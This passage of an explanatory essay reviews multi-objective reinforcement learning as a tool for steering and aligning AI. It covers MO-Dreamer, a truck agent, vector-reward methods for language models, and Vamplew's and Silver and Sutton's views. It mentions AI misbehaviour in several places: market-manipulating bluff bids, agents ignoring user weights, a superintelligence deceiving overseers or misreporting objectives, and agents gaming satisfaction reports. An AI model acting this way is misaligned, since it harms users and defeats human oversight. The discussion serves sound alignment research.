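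Over ten runs, MO-Dreamer's average regret per episode was 0.066 when the weights changed every episode, compared with 0.122 for the better of two earlier methods that learn without a world model. When the weights changed every 1,000 episodes, the figures were 0.061 and 0.129. MO-Dreamer's results varied more between runs when the weights changed often. It did better than the earlier methods even when it could see only the part of the map around the cart.

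Källström and Heintz removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which mattered. Removing imagined utility functions raised regret from 0.061 to 0.092 when the weights changed rarely, but hardly affected it when they changed often. This makes sense because an agent given new weights in every episode already trains on a variety of them.

They also removed a mechanism that keeps episodes with varied results in the agent's memory. Regret under rare weight changes then rose to 0.101, and in some runs the agent kept favouring one ore whatever weights the user set, though it often recovered later. An agent that accepts weights as an input doesn't necessarily follow them, which matters if people are to rely on tuning for oversight.

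The second test, Deep Sea Treasure, went less well. A submarine chooses between treasures that are worth more the deeper they lie, and loses a point for every step towards one. MO-Dreamer learned quickly and had the lowest regret over the whole experiment, but it ended with worse policies than the earlier methods. After the first 20,000 of 100,000 steps, its average regret was 0.459 with frequent changes, compared with 0.330 for the best earlier method. With rare changes, the figures were 0.382 and 0.339. A few bad runs raised MO-Dreamer's averages considerably. Källström and Heintz suggest that its memory may have been too small to hold enough trips to the deeper treasures.

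Källström and Heintz used a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which every treasure is the best choice under some linear weighting, so the benchmark contains none of the compromises that weighted sums miss. They leave non-linear utility functions to future work. Both benchmarks are small, with two or three objectives and simple maps. MO-Dreamer and the tunable agent are both given the exact weights, so neither has to work out what a user wants. An instructor who wants a slightly bolder opponent still has to find the weights that produce one. In 2019, Källström and Heintz listed better ways of learning users' preferences as a topic for further research.

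### A truck with adjustable priorities

Other researchers have since applied the same general idea to road transport. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), an agent makes driving decisions for a truck on a highway, balancing safety, time and energy. Like Källström's agents, it takes the user's priorities as an input to its policy.

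Källström and Heintz had their simulated pilot choose a turn or straight flight every second, and concluded that such low-level control may not be the best way to learn tactics. Källström later found in the thesis that splitting decisions into levels can make learning more efficient. The truck agent makes only the higher-level decisions. It chooses among eight general instructions, such as keeping a gap of one, two or three seconds to the vehicle ahead, changing the desired speed by 1 metre per second, or starting a lane change. Conventional controllers then carry out the manoeuvre.

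The truck's objectives are also closer to quantities that a company already tracks. The time objective measures the cost of the driver and the energy objective measures the cost of energy, so a haulier could base those two weights on wages and energy prices, but safety has no market price. The safety objective also combines avoiding collisions with reaching the destination within a time limit. Giving safety more weight increases the importance of both, so a user can't use that weight to specify that a crash is worse than a late arrival.

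## Would separate rewards make an agent safer or better aligned?

Källström's experiments tested whether agents follow the weights their users set. This is a much narrower question than whether people can keep a powerful AI system under control. In the position paper, Vamplew and colleagues discuss what would make an AGI aligned, meaning that it respects human needs and ethics.

### Pebbles and paperclips

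Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that gets a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, the agent might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry stone to make pebbles, and eventually build a company. They meant the example to show how much intelligence one simple reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues think it closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In their version, a superintelligent machine tasked with making paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. Neither reward has an upper limit or a penalty for the damage done along the way.

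The same problem can arise on a small scale. Vamplew and colleagues describe software agents that trade home-generated electricity for households. Each agent tries to keep its household comfortable and its bills low. It might earn the most reward by making bluff bids and manipulating the market, but other people would find this unacceptable.

They propose rewarding the agent for other things too, such as safety and ethical conduct. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley add laws and social norms in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, an Alignment Forum post that Källström did not co-write. They note that these aims can conflict, since breaking a law is sometimes the safest thing to do.

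But an agent with many rewards still maximises one utility when it acts, as acknowledged in the forum post. Suppose the pebble collector's utility is the number of pebbles minus 1,000 for each person it injures. It will injure someone whenever that brings in more than 1,000 extra pebbles. If pebbles beyond the first 500 added no utility, the agent would never gain from an action certain to injure someone, though it might still gain from one with a small risk of injury. A designer could put the same penalty and cap into a scalar reward, so the protection comes from what the designers include and from the shape of the utility function. Separate rewards help more modestly, by letting anyone see the penalty for an injury and object to its size.

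One reader of the post asked what multiple objectives offer beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. Vamplew repeated the points about missed compromises and changing preferences, and also argued that it is very hard to write a scalar reward that covers everything alignment requires. This argument is about how easily designers make mistakes, and the post's three authors had some experience that supports it. When they worked on agents that avoid side effects, finding a safe policy for some problems took much more tuning with a single objective than with several. Another reader liked the multi-objective approach but had moved on to designs that don't depend purely on maximising reward, which address the pebble problem more directly.

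### Whose trade-off is it?

Vamplew and colleagues don't expect designers to get the rewards right, "especially not in one go". An AI system can only get its ethics from people, but philosophers are divided on basic ethical questions, and moral intuitions differ between political parties. Priorities also change while a system is in use. The forum post cites quick shifts in attitudes to climate change, animal rights and public health.

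Vamplew and colleagues add that engineers are the wrong people to settle these questions. Most are not ethicists or lawyers, they don't own the benefits of the system, and they may not be responsible for it once it is running. Engineers who choose the weights inside a scalar reward settle the trade-off for everyone else, whereas a vector reward lets them leave that choice to others.

Somebody still has to decide how to weigh the separate rewards, and the position paper says little about who. It lists six things a self-driving car should keep low: travel time, energy use, and expected harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. If the owner sets the weights, they can give harm to other people a weight of zero. A regulator could forbid that, but would then be deciding part of the trade-off itself.

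The number of possible weight settings also grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each weight is a multiple of a tenth and the weights add up to 1, two objectives allow 11 settings and six allow 3,003. No overseer will compare 3,003 policies, so somebody has to choose a few to show them. That person is likely to be an engineer, who would regain some of the influence that separate rewards were supposed to take away. Engineers also decide what each objective measures, and users can't reweight things that engineers have combined into one objective, as with the truck agent's safety objective.

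Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues later wrote *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) without Källström. It presents vector rewards as a tool for pluralistic alignment, which means aligning AI with several conflicting values or groups of people. In the forum comments, Vamplew suggests making each ethical framework a separate objective and having the agent look for the best compromise when the frameworks disagree. But which compromise is best depends on how much each framework matters, and people disagree about that too.

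### The review-and-adjust cycle

To deal with mistakes and changing values, Vamplew and colleagues propose a version of the review-and-adjust cycle from the practical guide:

1. The agent learns a set of policies, each of which would be best under some utility function.
2. An overseer selects one of them.
3. The agent carries it out.
4. The overseer reviews the outcome, together with the agent's explanation of how it chose.
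5. The overseer changes the selection, the utility function or the objectives, and the cycle starts again.

Reviews should happen at regular intervals as well as after accidents. Vamplew and colleagues consider a procedure like this a moral imperative for AI designers.

Suppose a review finds that an electricity-trading agent has been placing bluff bids. If honest bidding was already one of its objectives, the overseer can switch to a policy that gives honesty more weight, without retraining the agent. If nobody had thought to measure honesty, every policy in the set may bluff, and the overseer has to add an objective and retrain the agent. As with a scalar reward, the missing objective isn't added until somebody notices the harm.

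The forum post suggests reducing this risk by using several independently specified reward signals. This would help if one signal measured safety badly and another measured it well, but not if everybody overlooked the same thing. The cycle also relies on people being able to recover from the first mistake, which is a reasonable assumption for household electricity but not for the paperclip maximiser.

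The first step also has a mathematical limit. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, points out that some utility functions have no best policy, even in tasks with finitely many states and actions, although the position paper refers to policies for "all possible utility functions". Suppose one action returns (1, 0), another returns (0, 1), and the agent may choose between them at random. The user wants the highest possible average for the first objective, provided that the average for the second is above zero. Choosing the first action 99% of the time is good and 99.9% is better, but 100% breaks the condition, so there is always a better policy. In practice, 99.9% would probably satisfy the user. Rodriguez-Soto works out conditions under which a best policy is sure to exist, and designers could use them to decide which utility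 functions they can safely claim an algorithm covers.

The forum post also acknowledges that learning from several rewards generally takes more computation than learning from one, and that the difference grows with the number of objectives. The algorithms are less mature too, as multi-objective work made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research when the post appeared.

### A parrot in the factory

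An agent sometimes has to act before people can review its decision. Vamplew and colleagues imagine an automated factory in which a parrot gets loose. The AI system running the factory recognises an animal, but it has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production, so it should ask a responsible person what trade-off to make. If it can't reach one, it should shut the factory down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time to ask or to shut down safely, so the system has to act on its best guess and report what it did for people to review.

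Separate objectives help here because they show exactly what the system is unsure of. Suppose stopping the line would save the parrot but reduce output by 200 products. If the system estimates that people would give up between 500 and 1,000 products to save a parrot, it can stop the line without asking. If its estimate runs from 50 to 1,000, it doesn't know whether people would accept losing 200, so it should ask.

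The reward vector doesn't supply these estimates, however. Vamplew and colleagues say that the agent would also need probabilistic methods. An agent with a scalar reward could be uncertain about what its reward should be and defer to people too. Both designs also depend on someone having given animals a value, because otherwise the agent would treat the parrot as just an obstruction.

The claim about explanations depends more directly on keeping the rewards separate. According to Vamplew and colleagues, an agent with one reward can report little more than what it perceived and that it chose the action with the highest expected reward. The forum post describes an agent that could explain that turning left takes a few seconds longer than turning right but halves the chance of hitting a person.

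Such an agent could also work out what it would have done under another trade-off. Suppose it expects the left turn to take 64 seconds with a 1% chance of a collision, and the right turn to take 60 seconds with a 2% chance. The left turn takes 4 seconds longer but leads to one fewer collision per hundred turns on average, so it is better whenever a collision is counted as worse than a 400-second delay. The agent can report this threshold, and a person who thinks it is far too low or too high knows what to change. An agent that had learned only the combined score of each turn couldn't calculate it.

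The explanation is only as accurate as the agent's estimates, though, and it covers only the objectives someone named. It would also mislead if the agent didn't follow its weights, as sometimes happened with MO-Dreamer.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that all of this may fail with a superintelligent system. Such a system might want to deceive its overseers and be very good at it, or its reasoning might be too complex for people to follow. They still argue that trying to oversee it is better than not trying, and that several objectives would make it more transparent than a single objective would, though they don't claim that this would guarantee a manageable system.

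I find it hard to see how the greater transparency would survive deliberate deception.

An agent trying to mislead its overseers could misreport six objectives as easily as one. The position paper also allows the overseer in the cycle to be another AGI, or even the AGI under review, in which case the cycle alone would not keep people in charge.

### Separate rewards in language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice, because they want answers that are correct, helpful, safe and short. Most add the rewards up. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of training methods, describes the usual approach as a calibrated weighted sum, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls such sums the dominant practical workaround. Several groups have recently compared weighted sums with methods that keep the rewards separate for longer.

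Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, studied GRPO, a common algorithm in which a model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average total reward from the answer's total, then dividing by the spread of the group's totals. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, with each reward worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the better answer scores about 0.71. It scores the same if the totals are 0 and 2, so meeting both requirements counts no more than meeting one. Their method, also called GDPO, rescales each reward separately before adding them, so the better answer scores about 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second.

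Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO.

They also found that changing a weight may do very little. They rewarded a model for correct answers to mathematics problems and for staying under 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to one set of competition problems by less than a percentage point, with either method. The length limit was so much easier to learn than correctness that the model still optimised for it. The weight had a steadier effect once the researchers gave the length reward only for correct answers. An overseer who lowered a safety or speed weight in a similar system could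 wrongly assume that the system's behaviour had changed.

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps rewards separate until a later stage. For each reward, it calculates the change to the network that would increase that reward most. If the two changes are compatible, ORPG limits how far the larger one dominates. If they conflict, it removes the part of each that works against the other, or protects one of them if the designers have given it priority. Over three training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, ORPG averaged 5.59 for usefulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, compared with 5.11 and 6.41 for GRPO, which added the rewards first. GDPO barely improved on GRPO in this test, so how a method recombines the rewards matters as well as whether it separates them.

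These results support the argument that adding up rewards too early discards useful information. They offer less support for the argument about human control, since GDPO and ORPG each produce a model with one trade-off that users can't adjust.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, come closer to Källström's tunable agent. Their method, MOC, puts the user's weights at the start of the prompt, so one language model can serve many preferences. They compared it with five separate models, each trained on a different fixed weighted sum of the rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness. They measured hypervolume, the area of score combinations that at least one result in a set matches or beats. MOC scored 10.22 and the five models together scored 9.05. MOC had an advantage because it contributed results for eleven weightings instead of five, but two other adjustable methods with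 the same eleven weightings scored only 9.26 and 8.91. The scores came from reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice the difference.

One of MOC's eleven settings gives harmlessness no weight. A company offering the control to the public would probably want to block that end of the range. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, instead put the rewards in a fixed order of priority. They train a specialist model for each reward and use the specialists to correct a student model, removing any part of a correction that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist. With two specialists, the student kept the full gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and 46.9% of the gain in conciseness. A fixed order could keep a user's other preferences from overriding safety, though Jang and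 colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

### Have Silver and Sutton changed their position?

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, Richard Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton wrote that a single reward signal does not, on the surface, seem to meet the needs of a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They suggest a reward that adapts to the user. If someone asks for help getting fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward for the agent. The user's reported satisfaction would then be used to adjust how the network combines these signals.

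Silver and Sutton apply the idea to the paperclip maximiser. If people showed concern, the system could change the reward before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and warn that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

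Both sides now want rewards that draw on many signals, and both expect to correct them after seeing the results. But Silver and Sutton's network still "outputs a scalar reward", so the trade-off between signals is made inside the network. A user can say they are dissatisfied without learning how much sleep the system would give up for another thousand steps. Vamplew and colleagues want the user to see that figure and the agent to have learned other policies before anyone complains.

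In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes strongly disputes that Silver and Sutton know, even in outline, how to make powerful agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. One difficulty is that an agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction can gain by influencing what the user reports, even if the user is no better off. The review-and-adjust cycle has a similar weakness because it depends on an overseer's judgment of results that the agent helps to explain.
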